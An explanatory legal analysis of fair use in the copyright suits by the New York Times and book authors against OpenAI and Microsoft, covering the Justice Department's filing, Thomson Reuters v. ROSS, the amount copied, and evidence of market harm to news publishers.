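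Suppose a university trained the same model on the same articles and gave it away. The model would learn the same patterns, and the university's purpose would differ from a newspaper's as much as OpenAI's does. OpenAI's training could hardly be fair if the university's were not, but if the university's were fair, the plaintiffs would need to explain why charging for the model changes the result.

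The plaintiffs can answer the department's point about motive with *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), in which the Supreme Court said that whether the user wants money matters less than whether it profits from a work without paying the customary price. In *Warhol*, the justices weighed commercialism against the degree of difference in purpose, and the foundation's licence fee counted against it because the difference was small. The department's point about motive therefore depends on its point about purpose. If Stein finds that ChatGPT and the Times serve similar purposes, OpenAI's revenue would weigh heavily against fair use.

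Two 2026 decisions of the Third Circuit, the appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, show the same pattern. In one, according to Justia's *U.S. 3rd Circuit Court of Appeals Opinion Summaries*, the court upheld a ruling in favour of a for-profit company that had published technical standards that governments had already made part of the law. The trial judge had found the use transformative because it gave the public access to the law, even though it was partly commercial. In the other, *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, a company that copied for a competing product lost.

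### What *Warhol* did to the older cases

The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, filed an amicus brief supporting the plaintiffs. It argues that training has no transformative purpose and that, even if it did, this wouldn't decide the case. It also says *Warhol* "significantly undermined" the earlier decisions OpenAI relies on, and it accuses the companies of trying to "extract categorical holdings where there are none".

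*Warhol* made the test harder to pass. Before 2023, some courts treated a use as transformative because the defendant had added something new. The *Warhol* majority asked whether the new use had a distinct purpose and, where the purposes overlapped, why the defendant needed to copy that particular work. Under that test, OpenAI can't win the first factor merely by showing that language models are new and valuable.

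But "significantly undermined" seems too strong. The *Warhol* majority cited *Google Books* with approval and explained *Oracle* without overruling any of it. Neither case depended on the idea that novelty is enough. The Alliance has a stronger argument when it distinguishes the older cases one at a time.

Search engines are the easiest to distinguish. Google's book search directs people to books, and the image search engines that courts approved in the 2000s showed thumbnails that linked to the websites with the full pictures. A chatbot's answer may give a reader no reason to visit the original source.

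On *Oracle*, the Alliance cites a commentary about the Second Circuit's 2021 ruling against the Warhol foundation. The foundation had asked the judges to reconsider after Google won *Oracle*. They kept their result and explained that *Oracle*, as a case about functional computer code, might apply less to a photograph. That makes it harder to base a general rule for prose on *Oracle*, at least in New York.

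The reverse engineering precedent is harder for the Alliance to answer. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the games company Accolade copied Sega's programs to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, ruled that this was fair use because copying was the only way to reach the unprotected functional parts. Sag treats training as similar because the company copies protected text to learn things that nobody owns, and the finished product usually contains none of the text. The Alliance can respond that Accolade wanted a specific technical fact it could get in no other way, while OpenAI wanted good writing and had other sources of it. The strength of this response depends on how much useful text OpenAI could have got without copying the plaintiffs' work.

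### Building a rival product

The Times's argument that OpenAI copied its journalism to build commercial substitutes mainly concerns the fourth factor, but it is also relevant to the purpose of the copying. If the companies copied news articles so that a chatbot could tell people the news, the copying served the same purpose as the articles.

OpenAI replied with studies suggesting that ChatGPT's answers don't substitute for the Times. The department pointed out that the newspaper uses language models itself. This is modest evidence that the models are general tools, because a newspaper would have little use for a tool that only replaced newspapers, but it doesn't show that the copying was fair.

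Copying can also be fair use when the resulting product competes with the copyright owner's. In *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), a company copied the PlayStation's internal software while developing a program that let people play PlayStation games on a computer. The program competed directly with Sony's console, but the Ninth Circuit found the copying fair because the finished program contained none of Sony's code.

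The Times's argument fits grounding better than training. A model that finished training last spring can't report last night's council vote from its parameters. ChatGPT has to fetch a current article and summarise it, which looks much more like what a newspaper does. But the department didn't defend grounding. Stein could accept the Times's point about rival products and still find that the earlier training had a different purpose, although he would have to decide how far OpenAI intended the trained model to be used for grounding.

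### Whether models absorb expression

Another objection is that the department's phrase "statistical patterns" leaves out much of what a model learns. The US Copyright Office made this argument in a May 2025 report on AI training. It wrote that models learn from very long texts and absorb how authors select and arrange words across sentences, paragraphs and whole documents. Selection and arrangement are most of what makes writing expressive. The Office still thought training on a large and varied dataset would often be transformative, but it rejected the idea that training is non-expressive by nature.

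The way training error is calculated gives this objection some support. The error depends on how well the model predicts the reporter's exact next word, even if it is a surprising verb, and not on whether the model has learned the facts of the council story. Training therefore directly targets expression, even if the model mostly retains general patterns afterwards.

Alsup heard a version of this argument in *Bartz*, where the authors said that Anthropic had wanted the creative elements of their books. He asked whether someone would infringe copyright by reading the modern classics for their exceptional expression, memorising them and then writing in a blend of their best styles. "Of course not," he answered, because copyright doesn't cover a style or a method of writing.

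Sag's October brief dismisses the objection as "vague assertions" that models "approximate" or "absorb" expressive value. Under his principle, the test is whether the copying communicates an author's original expression to a new audience. A model may have learned a great deal from how a reporter builds a story, but it doesn't communicate the reporter's expression unless its answers reproduce something that copyright protects.

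This answer is persuasive for a model that rarely repeats its training texts. It differs from the department's argument, which is that the model learns patterns and not expression. Sag's principle allows the model to learn from expression so long as readers don't receive that expression. His version is easier to defend against engineers' objections, but it makes the fairness of training depend partly on what the model produces.

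### *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*

Four weeks after the government's filing, a federal appeals court ruled for the first time on copying to train an AI system, and the AI company lost. The dispute was about Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in a court opinion, and link each one to the relevant passage. The opinions themselves are not protected by copyright.

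ROSS Intelligence was a start-up founded to let lawyers search case law with ordinary questions. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, described how the company trained its system. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, and labelled each passage great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions, and the "great" answers were most often the passages that Westlaw had linked to those headnotes. The system learned from these examples which passages answer which questions.

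ROSS's customers never saw a headnote. The system answered their questions with passages from about ten million judicial opinions, all free of copyright. But ROSS advertised itself as a competitor to Westlaw at similar prices, its executives hoped to replace Westlaw, and some law firms switched to ROSS. Thomson Reuters had also used the headnotes to train its own AI search function.

The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, wrote in 2023 that the copying would be transformative if ROSS's system "only studied the language patterns in the headnotes", according to Morrison Foerster's *Reuters v. ROSS*. The department now makes a very similar argument about OpenAI. Bibas reversed himself in February 2025, explaining that his earlier ruling "had not gone far enough", as Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2025) reported. His new opinion was the first by a US court to reach a conclusion on fair use and AI training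 data, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*. He found that ROSS and Westlaw had the same purpose. He also rejected ROSS's argument that the copying was fair because no headnote appeared in the product, according to Ballard Spahr (2025).

The appeal judges seemed sceptical of ROSS at the June 2026 hearing, where they questioned whether a system with the same end function as the original could be fair use (Sterne Kessler, *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*). On 29 September they upheld Bibas's ruling that ROSS had infringed 2,243 headnotes. Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and wrote that ROSS had used the headnotes for "a highly similar purpose".

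*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, on the first factor, the judges accepted that using headnotes inside a training process was "arguably" a little different from showing them to lawyers. But both companies used the headnotes to help people find the law, so the judges called the use "minimally transformative, at best". They distinguished *Google Books* because Google's tool could lead readers to buy the books, whereas ROSS wanted to replace Westlaw. They distinguished *Sega* and *Oracle* because copying was necessary in those cases. ROSS could have written its questions from the free opinions, but it used the headnotes because they were quicker, and the court wrote that ease, unlike necessity, "is not a justification for copying".

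The second factor slightly favoured ROSS, since the headnotes were published and largely factual. Bibas had also given ROSS the third factor, but the appeals court gave it to Thomson Reuters. ROSS said it had taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, or about 22,000, so it must have been counting far more than the 2,243 in the ruling. The judges considered each headnote a complete work and thought ROSS had needed none of them. Thomson Reuters also won the fourth factor, since ROSS wanted to sell lawyers a replacement for Westlaw. ROSS argued unsuccessfully that the copying made the law easier to reach and that a ruling against it would hold back AI development.

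### What *ROSS* means for the government's argument

ROSS had tried to use the department's filing in its appeal. Thomson Reuters told the court that the filing didn't support ROSS's defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. The filing and the ruling can both be right, because the department wrote about large language models, which have many uses, while ROSS's search tool had only one. A Third Circuit decision also doesn't bind Stein.

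The judges also distinguished ROSS's system from generative AI. Montgomery-Reeves explained that it "would not create any new expression" and could only return existing passages. Bibas had also stressed that only non-generative AI was before him. This distinction could help OpenAI in New York, since Alsup found training transformative largely because the models could produce something new. It could also help the Times, since a system that writes, unlike ROSS's, can compete with writers.

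The court's reasoning is more troubling for the department. One could easily describe ROSS's training in the filing's terms, by saying that the company copied headnotes to teach software statistical patterns linking questions to answers, and that this purpose differs in kind from explaining the law to lawyers. The judges recognised that technical difference but gave it little weight, and asked what the finished product was for. If Stein did the same, he would have to compare the Times with ChatGPT rather than with the training process. OpenAI could still win that comparison because ChatGPT has many other uses, but it would need evidence about how people use the product.

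The ruling also conflicts with a broad reading of Sag's principle. ROSS's customers received public court opinions and none of Thomson Reuters's expression, yet the court ruled that the copying was not fair use. Sag's October brief, written a month after the ruling, cites it only when discussing lawful access to works. He could argue that the judges were wrong, or that ROSS, by competing directly with Westlaw, did the kind of significant harm for which his principle makes an exception.

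Whether OpenAI needed to copy the works may matter more in New York than the question of need did in *ROSS*. OpenAI can't claim that it had a free equivalent of everything it copied, as ROSS did with its ten million opinions. *What Thomson Reuters v. Ross Does and Doesn’t Say About Fair Use*, a JD Supra commentary on Bibas's ruling, argues that he turned a test of reasonable necessity into one of strict necessity. It calls this bad policy because the law should encourage copying that makes use of unprotected ideas and functions. If Stein agreed, OpenAI would have to show only that it reasonably needed a very large body of good prose. Under a strict test, the Times could ask why that prose had to include its archive.

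The title of Madigan (2026) states the Copyright Alliance's view of the decision, *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) called the ruling a disservice to fair use and accused the judges of misapplying merger, the doctrine that copyright doesn't protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, copyright lawyers expected litigants to test the court's reasoning in other AI cases almost at once.

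Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reported that ROSS has asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question". Appeals courts rarely grant such requests, but if this one did, it would ordinarily withdraw the September opinion, and the Times would lose the support of the only appellate decision so far against training an AI system on copied text.

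## The amount copied and the nature of news articles

OpenAI trained on whole articles, and copying a whole work ordinarily counts against the copier under the third fair use factor. The department responds only in a footnote on the second and third factors in its 19-page filing. According to Sterne Kessler, the footnote rests on one reason, that training does not make the copied works "accessible to the public" as competing substitutes. The summary of the filing in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (2026) covers only the first and fourth factors.

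Courts often treat the second and third factors briefly too. Microsoft (2026) argues to Stein that both "carry little weight" because training is so transformative. But the plaintiffs' simplest fact, that the companies copied entire articles, is strongest under the third factor.

### What the public could see in *Google Books*

The department's reason comes from the Second Circuit's *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc.* (2015), the book search case. Judge Leval started from the usual rule that copying more of a work, or its most important parts, makes fair use less likely, because a larger copy is more likely to replace the original. He then found that Google's purpose justified copying entire books, since a search tool that held only half of a book couldn't reliably tell a user whether a word appears in it.

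For the snippets, he added that the amount copied matters less than the amount "made accessible to a public" that might use it as a substitute. Google showed at most three snippets per search term, never more than one from a page, and repeating the search brought up the same ones. It permanently blocked one snippet on every page and one page in every ten, about 22% of the text. It showed no snippets from dictionaries or cookbooks, where a few lines may be all the user wants.

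The plaintiffs' researchers searched for weeks and never recovered as much as 16% of any book, and what they found was mostly in scattered pieces. Leval thought even this figure overstated the danger, since a reader would get little from all of a book's words if they were listed in alphabetical order. But he wrote that a coherent block of 16% "would raise a very different question".

The Second Circuit approved complete copies that were reasonable for Google's purpose and did not give the public a substitute for the originals. The department's footnote, as Sterne Kessler describes it, relies only on the lack of a substitute.

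### One article under three tests

Suppose OpenAI copies a 1,000-word article in full and trains a model on it. ChatGPT might then show users none of the article, a passage of 50 consecutive words, or the full text. The table gives the share of the article that counts under each test and which side the third factor favors.

| Text shown | Counting the copy itself | *Google Books* | The department's test, applied to training alone |
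|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100%, against fair use | 0%, for fair use | 0%, for fair use |
| 50 words | 100%, against | 5%, probably for | 0%, for |
| All 1,000 words | 100%, against | 100%, against | 0%, for |

The department argues that training and output are separate uses. If ChatGPT reprinted a whole 1,000-word article, the department would count all 1,000 words against the output and none against the training. Under this argument, because nobody reads the copies used for training, a developer could never lose the third fair use factor, the amount copied, on training.

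*Google Books* gives only partial support for this. Leval discussed the search function and the snippets separately, but the same scans served both, and he approved the scanning for a tool that showed snippets "at least as snippet view is presently designed". If Google had displayed whole chapters, it would have had trouble defending the scans by arguing that nobody read the copies on its servers. In 2024 the Second Circuit ruled against the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that scanned entire books and lent the digital copies free. That case is close to the last row of the table.

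The 50-word result is probable rather than certain because a short passage can be the most valuable part of a work. In 1979 *The Nation*, a political magazine, obtained former President Gerald Ford's unpublished memoir and printed an article that quoted about 300 of its roughly 200,000 words (about 0.15%), including passages on his pardon of Richard Nixon. The Supreme Court ruled against the magazine in *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985) because those words were "the heart of the book".

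A newspaper could say the same about a striking opening paragraph. However, the justices gave great weight to the fact that Ford's memoir was unpublished, and *The Nation* had picked out the best passages for its readers. *Harper & Row* is therefore a better precedent against a ChatGPT answer that reprints the core of an article than against training on articles the Times has already published.

The first column is also too simple, because courts that count the copy still ask why the defendant made it. In *ROSS*, Bibas found in 2025 that the third factor favored the company because no customer saw a headnote. His reasoning is close to the department's. The Third Circuit upheld his ruling in September 2026 but disagreed with him on this factor, because the judges thought ROSS had taken complete works it didn't need.

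### Whether training needs whole works

Alsup and Chhabria both considered whether the developer needed the copying, and both decided the third factor in the developer's favor. HackerNoon's *Judge Finds AI Training on Complete Books ‘Reasonably Necessary’*, a reprint of part of Alsup's order in *Bartz*, shows that he compared the amount copied with the work itself and then, "more importantly", with the purpose of the copying. Anthropic had copied entire books. It didn't need any particular book, but it needed a very large number of them, and Alsup reasoned that using any one was "about as reasonable as the next".

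The U.S. Copyright Office's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, an official summary of the case, adds that the judge also relied on Anthropic having revealed no copies to the public. The third factor also favoured Anthropic's scans of books it had bought, but counted against its pirated library.

In *Kadrey*, Chhabria found it "reasonably necessary" for Meta to use entire books, reasoning that a whole book trains a model better than half of one. OpenAI (2026) quotes that finding in its brief against the book authors and adds that its models needed patterns that emerge only across hundreds of billions or trillions of words.

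This is a better argument than the department's because it explains why OpenAI copied whole works. But as under the first factor, OpenAI's need for a great deal of text doesn't show that it needed these plaintiffs' text. The Authors Guild and the other book authors say OpenAI and Microsoft both admit that they could have built a working model without the plaintiffs' books.

They also cite one of Stein's own decisions, *Byrne v. BBC* (2001), about a broadcast on Irish politics that used a copyrighted song. Stein wrote that "equally informative non-infringing alternatives" would have defeated the BBC's justification even if it had recorded the song for news reporting. He was discussing the first factor, but the third raises much the same question of whether the copying was needed.

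Alsup's reasoning answers part of this objection. Every copyright owner could truthfully say that the model would have worked without her book, and if each of them won on that ground, the developer could use none of their books. But the book authors also argue more broadly that OpenAI could have used works whose copyright had expired. Stein would then need to know whether enough good text of that kind exists, and the department's footnote doesn't help answer that question.

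The Copyright Office's May 2025 report on AI training took a position between the two sides. It said copying whole works ordinarily weighs against fair use, but the third factor may weigh less heavily if the developer has effective safeguards to keep the model from reproducing protected material. This follows *Google Books* fairly closely. OpenAI also relies on its safeguards, the refusals and the filter, under this factor. The Justice Department's argument would apply equally to a developer with no safeguards, because no reader sees the training copies.

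OpenAI's comparison with the *Google Books* figures is slightly too favorable to OpenAI. The 4.4% it reports for news articles is the upper limit of an average, so the share could be much higher for some articles. In *Google Books*, the researchers never obtained as much as 16% of any book. Google's snippets were also mostly scattered, while a regurgitated passage keeps its sentences in order. Still, 4.4% of a 1,000-word article is 44 words, and few people would accept that in place of the article.

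### Facts and wording in the news

Copyright doesn't protect the facts a newspaper reports. The leading case is *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), in which a publisher copied listings from a rural telephone company's directory. The Supreme Court held that names, towns and telephone numbers are facts and that putting them in alphabetical order takes no originality. Copyright can protect an original selection or arrangement of facts, but hard work alone isn't enough. In a passage of its filing that Techdirt reproduces, the department quoted *Feist* for the principle that others may "build freely upon the ideas and information" in a work.

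This rule is hard on publishers. PPC Land reports that the Times spends close to $2 billion a year producing about half a million works, or roughly $4,000 each. Under *Feist*, that expense gives it no right to stop anyone from repeating what its reporters found. In the council story, anyone can use the vote and the size of the budget, but copyright protects the reporter's sentences and any original choice of which details to include and how to arrange them.

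OpenAI argues from this that the second factor favours it, because the articles are published and "highly factual". Its lawyers quote a copyright treatise that says newspapers "typically contain little expression". Their examples are a page of sports results from July 1941, a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics and a list of Colorado snow totals. These probably have very little protection, but OpenAI chose them from more than 10.8 million works, many of which must be ordinary reporting, features and criticism.

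The Second Circuit rejected the broad form of this argument in *Google Books*, writing that nobody could seriously argue that others may "freely copy and re-disseminate news reports" because news is factual. The Supreme Court had remarked in *Harper & Row* that the law recognises a greater need to spread factual works than fiction. Judge Leval, who wrote the *Google Books* opinion, thought this probably meant only that people often need to quote factual writing to test it or rely on it accurately. All three plaintiffs' books in that case were factual, and he did not count that in Google's favour.

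He did say that the second factor favoured Google for another reason: its tool gave people information about the books and didn't replace their protected expression. The department's footnote probably rests on this passage. The passage is a reasonable basis for saying that the second factor needn't hurt OpenAI, but it makes that factor depend almost entirely on the first and fourth. A model also differs from Google's tool because it doesn't usually give readers information about the articles it was trained on.

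In *Bartz*, the second factor counted against Anthropic because it had chosen the books "for their expressive qualities". OpenAI can try to distinguish the news cases by saying, as it does, that it collected a broad sweep of web text and didn't target news or any other category. That is plausible for a general crawl of the web, but hardly for the New York Times Annotated Corpus, which consists entirely of the newspaper's articles.

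In response to the book authors, OpenAI concedes that the works are creative but says it copied them only for linguistic patterns, facts and common idioms. That argument raises the same dispute as the first factor, over whether models absorb expression.

None of this is likely to decide the case. Anthropic won on training even though the second factor, the nature of the copied work, went against it, and ROSS lost despite winning that factor. According to Jenner & Block, Judge Bibas thought that writing headnotes took less creativity than writing a novel. Most news articles probably fall between the two in creativity.

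### Repeated copying

The Times objects mainly to the scale of the copying. According to PPC Land, the news plaintiffs say in their joint brief that the companies copied entire archives at five stages, starting with acquisition. The book authors say nobody disputes that training involves numerous copies, some made while assembling and processing the datasets and others during training itself. In *Bartz*, Anthropic admitted that it couldn't practically estimate how many times it had copied each book, according to HackerNoon's *Anthropic Admits to Copying Books en masse for Claude*, a reprint from the order.

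A Times article could have entered OpenAI's datasets more than once. One from 2005, for example, might have come from both the Annotated Corpus and Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of web pages that OpenAI used from GPT-3 onwards.

The third factor measures how much of a work the defendant used, so four copies of a 1,000-word article still amount to 100% of it. Repeated copying matters mainly because it makes memorisation more likely, and because a copy that stays in storage or goes to another company may serve some purpose besides training.

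The department's test is unclear on copies that leave OpenAI without reaching ordinary readers. The book authors complain that the defendants passed books to each other and to contractors. Neither Microsoft nor a contractor is "the public" in the everyday sense, but both are outsiders who received complete works. OpenAI could cite *Google Books*. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Authors Guild, Inc. v. Google Inc.* reports that Google kept copies on its servers and backup tapes and gave digital copies to participating libraries, and that the court found no infringement. But those libraries had supplied the printed books.

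Stein won't have to decide how the third factor applies to small fragments in the training data, because the Times and the Daily News want judgment now only for articles that pass a matching test. At least 80% of an article's three-word sequences must appear in the defendants' copy, and the two texts must share a run of 16 words. Articles that fail the test would go to a jury. The plaintiffs' experts remove quotations before comparing, probably because a newspaper doesn't own what its sources say. A 1,000-word article with no quotations has 998 three-word sequences, so at least 799 would have to match.

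The department's footnote also doesn't cover copying when ChatGPT browses the web, since the filing was about training. OpenAI argues separately that in over 96% of the alleged instances, it received only a short search-result snippet from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and never requested the page. When it does fetch a page, it says, the software extracts a limited excerpt that users don't see, and the model limits how many words from any one source can appear in an answer. Browsing resembles *Google Books* more closely than training does, because OpenAI takes less and restricts what it shows.

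### Text stored in the parameters

The book authors argue that training copies their word choice, sentence structure and other expression into the model. If they are right, at least about memorised passages, the finished model contains parts of their books, and OpenAI copies those parts again whenever it copies the model.

In *Bartz*, Alsup assumed for the sake of argument that Anthropic's models held compressed copies of the books, and he still found the training to be fair use. The Copyright Office was more cautious in its 2025 report, saying that a model's parameters could themselves be an infringing copy if the model had memorised substantial protected expression.

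It is hard to say whether a memorised passage is "accessible to the public". The department could say that it isn't unless ChatGPT produces it, and ChatGPT very rarely does. But Leval considered what determined researchers could extract from Google's tool over several weeks, as well as what ordinary users had seen. By that standard, Stein should give some weight to the experts' forced tests, although he could give less to prompts sent to models that the public can't use.

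The problem is greater for developers that let anyone download their models. Users with the parameters can run the model without the developer's output filter and can try to train away its refusals. The disputed GPT models can't be downloaded, so Stein doesn't have to address the issue. But the department argued that training is generally fair use, and a general rule would also cover developers that publish their parameters, along with the passages memorised in them.

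## What counts as harm to the market for an article

Almost any new source of information draws some readers away from newspapers, so the outcome of the fourth fair use factor, market effect, depends on which losses a court counts. Sterne Kessler reports that the department's lawyers distinguished "some loss of sales", which doesn't defeat fair use, from "significant substitutive competition", which can.

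The phrase "some loss of sales" comes from *Google Books*. Leval accepted that some people would read a snippet and then not buy the book, but he held that the effect on the market had to be "meaningful or significant". His example was a student who wants to know when Franklin Roosevelt caught polio. A snippet from a biography gives the year, 1921, so the student no longer needs the book. The biographer loses a sale, but the biographer's copyright doesn't cover that fact.

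The department's argument about training runs as follows:

1. A loss counts only if the copying gives the public enough of the author's expression to take the place of the original.
2. Training "without more" generally reveals no such expression to anyone.
3. Training by itself therefore replaces no article.
4. A finished model's answer can replace an article, in the sense that matters, only if the two are substantially similar.

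Taken literally, the third step is hard to dispute, since nobody cancels a subscription because OpenAI has a copy of an article on its servers. But OpenAI trained its models to answer questions, and if Stein considers the answers too, the department has to rely on the fourth step, which is much more contentious.

### Three answers about one council vote

Suppose the council story begins, "It took nine hours, two recesses and one thrown binder, but the city has a budget." A reader asks ChatGPT what happened at the meeting.

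If ChatGPT prints the whole story, both sides would call that substitution, though only the Times would also hold it against the training.

ChatGPT might instead reply that the council passed a $2.1 billion budget on Tuesday by five votes to four. On the department's view this can't be harm, even if thousands of readers then don't read the article. The Times does count it as harm, and experts on its side say that ChatGPT substitutes for news because it "satisf[ies] user demand for information", according to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The precedents favour the department, because this answer contains even less of the author's wording than the Roosevelt snippet did.

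OpenAI also cites *NXIVM v. Ross Institute* (2004), a dispute over a critic's use of a seminar manual. The Second Circuit said that a court should consider the market effect of the defendant's use of the plaintiff's expression, not of the defendant's work as a whole. For the council story, this means comparing ChatGPT's answer with one that reports the same vote in entirely different words. If readers would skip the article either way, the use of the reporter's wording did not cause the Times's loss. The Times could reply that the proper comparison is with a ChatGPT that never trained on its articles, whose answers might be less informative and less well written. That comparison makes sense if the challenged use is the training, but the loss would still have to come from the articles' expression and not from their facts.

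The hardest case is a 150-word summary that follows the reporter's order, keeps the nine hours and the binder, and includes her explanation of why two members changed sides. Most people who read it wouldn't go on to read the article. The Times would call this harm, but under the department's test it is harm only if the summary is substantially similar to the article, however many people read the summary instead.

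The Second Circuit considered a similar question in *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline* (1999). Comline sold English abstracts of articles from a Japanese business newspaper. The judges rejected its fair use defence and found that most of the disputed abstracts infringed because they closely followed the articles' structure and wording. They cleared a couple that reported the same facts in a different arrangement. A summary that replaces an article can therefore be unlawful, but only if it takes more than the facts.

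Stein has been fairly strict with the news plaintiffs on this point. *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Hussain and Gordils, 2025) describes a later ruling in which he let the book authors' claims over outputs proceed. He contrasted those outputs with the summaries in the Times's case, which used only unprotected elements and differed from the articles in style, tone, length and sentence structure. He expressly left open whether the book outputs were fair use. My imaginary summary is closer to its original than the summaries in the Times's case were, so his ruling wouldn't necessarily protect it.

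Sag's view of market harm is slightly broader than the department's. In his October brief, he denies that the plaintiffs have suffered any harm from "expressive substitution", but he accepts that "indirect expressive substitution" may count "in appropriate circumstances".

### *TVEyes* and *Hachette*

Two other Second Circuit decisions are less favorable to OpenAI. Axios reported that the Times wants Stein to apply binding precedent of this kind instead of *Bartz* and *Kadrey*.

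In *Fox News v. TVEyes*, businesses and other professional clients paid TVEyes $500 a month for searchable television clips. The judges decided that the fourth fair use factor, market harm, favoured Fox because those clients were plainly willing to pay for the clips, and TVEyes was supplying Fox's programmes without paying Fox. The case shows that a useful research tool can harm the market for news even when its users mainly want to learn what happened.

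*Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024) is more helpful to the Times on the question of proof. Four publishers sued the Archive over 127 books it had scanned and lent online. For the most part, the Archive lent no more scanned copies of a book at once than it and its partner libraries held in print. Its experts studied sales and library lending and reported no sign of harm. The publishers produced no comparable data, but they won because the Archive had the burden of proving fair use and its figures didn't persuade the judges. The judges inferred that free digital copies of whole books would damage the market for those books, especially if other organisations started doing the same.

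That reasoning weakens a point OpenAI often makes, that the news plaintiffs have criticised its traffic study without producing their own, because they may not need one. According to PPC Land, the plaintiffs argue that the companies must disprove harm to both existing and potential markets.

But both decisions are consistent with the department's position on the council vote. TVEyes showed its clients Fox's footage, and the Archive lent complete books, so both resemble the answer that reprints the article. A judge can infer from common sense that people who get a free copy of a novel will buy fewer copies. It is much less obvious that learning the result of a vote substitutes for reading the reporter's prose.

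### Clicks in Copilot

The department's lawyers filed too early to address the evidence in the parties' motions. In a 21-page response on 28 September, the news plaintiffs said that the government had ignored the case record, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to give the Justice Department's fair-use statement* (2026).

The newspapers' best figure comes from Microsoft, whose chatbot Copilot (formerly Bing Chat) searches the web and links to its sources. Microsoft found that the click-through rate for links to the Times and the Daily News was 83% to 93% lower in Copilot than in ordinary Bing search. Davies and Guaglione (2026) reported this in *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense*, using material that became public on 17 September.

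Koebler (2026), in *‘Doom Loop’*, described the result as a fall of more than 90% in clicks to news sites on Bing. That would be more alarming than the actual result, which compares Bing search with Copilot. The comparison doesn't show how many visits the Times lost, because that also depends on how many people switched from search to Copilot and what they asked. Someone who types "New York Times" into Bing is probably trying to reach the website, and searches like that raise Bing's click rate. But the gap seems too large for such differences to explain all of it.

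The companies' own employees expected the same thing. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that publishers faced an "existential threat", according to *OpenAI’s Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an ‘Existential Threat’* (Katz, 2026). Davies and Guaglione quote Turley calling the products "largely substitutive, period" and predicting that they would become more so. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that getting information from a chatbot "has substituted" for going to the source. An OpenAI engineer said users "won't click" links, according to *Court Filing Quotes OpenAI Engineer* (Southern, 2026).

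This evidence strongly suggests that chatbots take some readers from news sites, but it is less clear as evidence of legal harm. An executive's description of a product as substitutive covers readers who wanted only the score or the vote count as well as readers who received the reporter's writing. Microsoft's low click-through rate has the same problem, since it doesn't show which of the three answers people were getting.

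The plaintiffs also cite figures from the head of Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites. In 2015, Google copied two pages for every visitor it sent to a site. By June 2025, PPC Land reports, Google copied 18 pages per visitor and OpenAI copied 1,500. This is good evidence that publishers get little in return for being copied. It doesn't measure lost readers, because the number of pages copied per visitor also rises when a company copies more pages but sends the same number of visitors.

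Stronger evidence that answers reduce clicks comes from outside the case. PPC Land also mentions a randomised study in which Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, cut clicks to publishers by 39.8%. Random assignment addresses the concern that chatbot users ask different questions. But the study concerns another company's search page, and it too counts clicks without separating those lost because an answer gave the facts from those lost because it copied an article's expression.

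On 6 October, the court granted OpenAI's motion over a study the plaintiffs had used in their case, and the plaintiffs withdrew the study. OpenAI says the plaintiffs' lawyers had failed to disclose that they paid for it.

### Traffic, subscriptions and chat logs

OpenAI's main evidence is a study by Avi Goldfarb, an economist it hired. Goldfarb used data on individuals to test whether starting to use ChatGPT changed how often they visited the plaintiffs' websites, and found no impact. The Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept had too few visitors in the data for this method, so he examined their overall traffic and found no impact either.

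In principle this is a better test than Microsoft's click-through figures, because it measures visits to the newspapers rather than behaviour inside a chatbot. Both results can be true. People may ignore the links in an answer because they would never have taken the question to the Times, and regular readers may still open the Times's app every morning. But if the study's method can't detect a 3% fall, its finding of "no impact" doesn't rule one out, and 3% of the Times's readers is a lot of people. Goldfarb also measured what ChatGPT had done so far, whereas Turley was talking about what better products would do.

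OpenAI adds that the Times is doing well. The paper passed its goal of 12 million subscribers in 2025 and expects 15 million by the end of 2027. Ziff Davis's revenue grew by 3.5% in 2025, and its annual report for that year didn't list generative AI as a material risk. Later results are mixed. PPC Land notes that the Times's digital advertising revenue rose 20.7% in the second quarter of 2026, to $114 million, but that Ziff Davis wrote down the value of its health business by $54.8 million as advertising fell.

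I would give these figures little weight in either direction. A company can grow while losing sales to a substitute, and a website can lose advertising for many reasons. Stein needs to know what would have happened without the copying, and he can't learn that from an annual report.

The age of the articles is a better argument for OpenAI. More than 95% of the Times works in the case came out before OpenAI existed, and two-thirds came out before 1981. OpenAI argues that even if people used ChatGPT to learn what those articles said, they would still need today's paper for today's news. The Times sells access to its archive, so old articles have some market, but probably few subscribers would leave because a model had been trained on articles from the 1970s.

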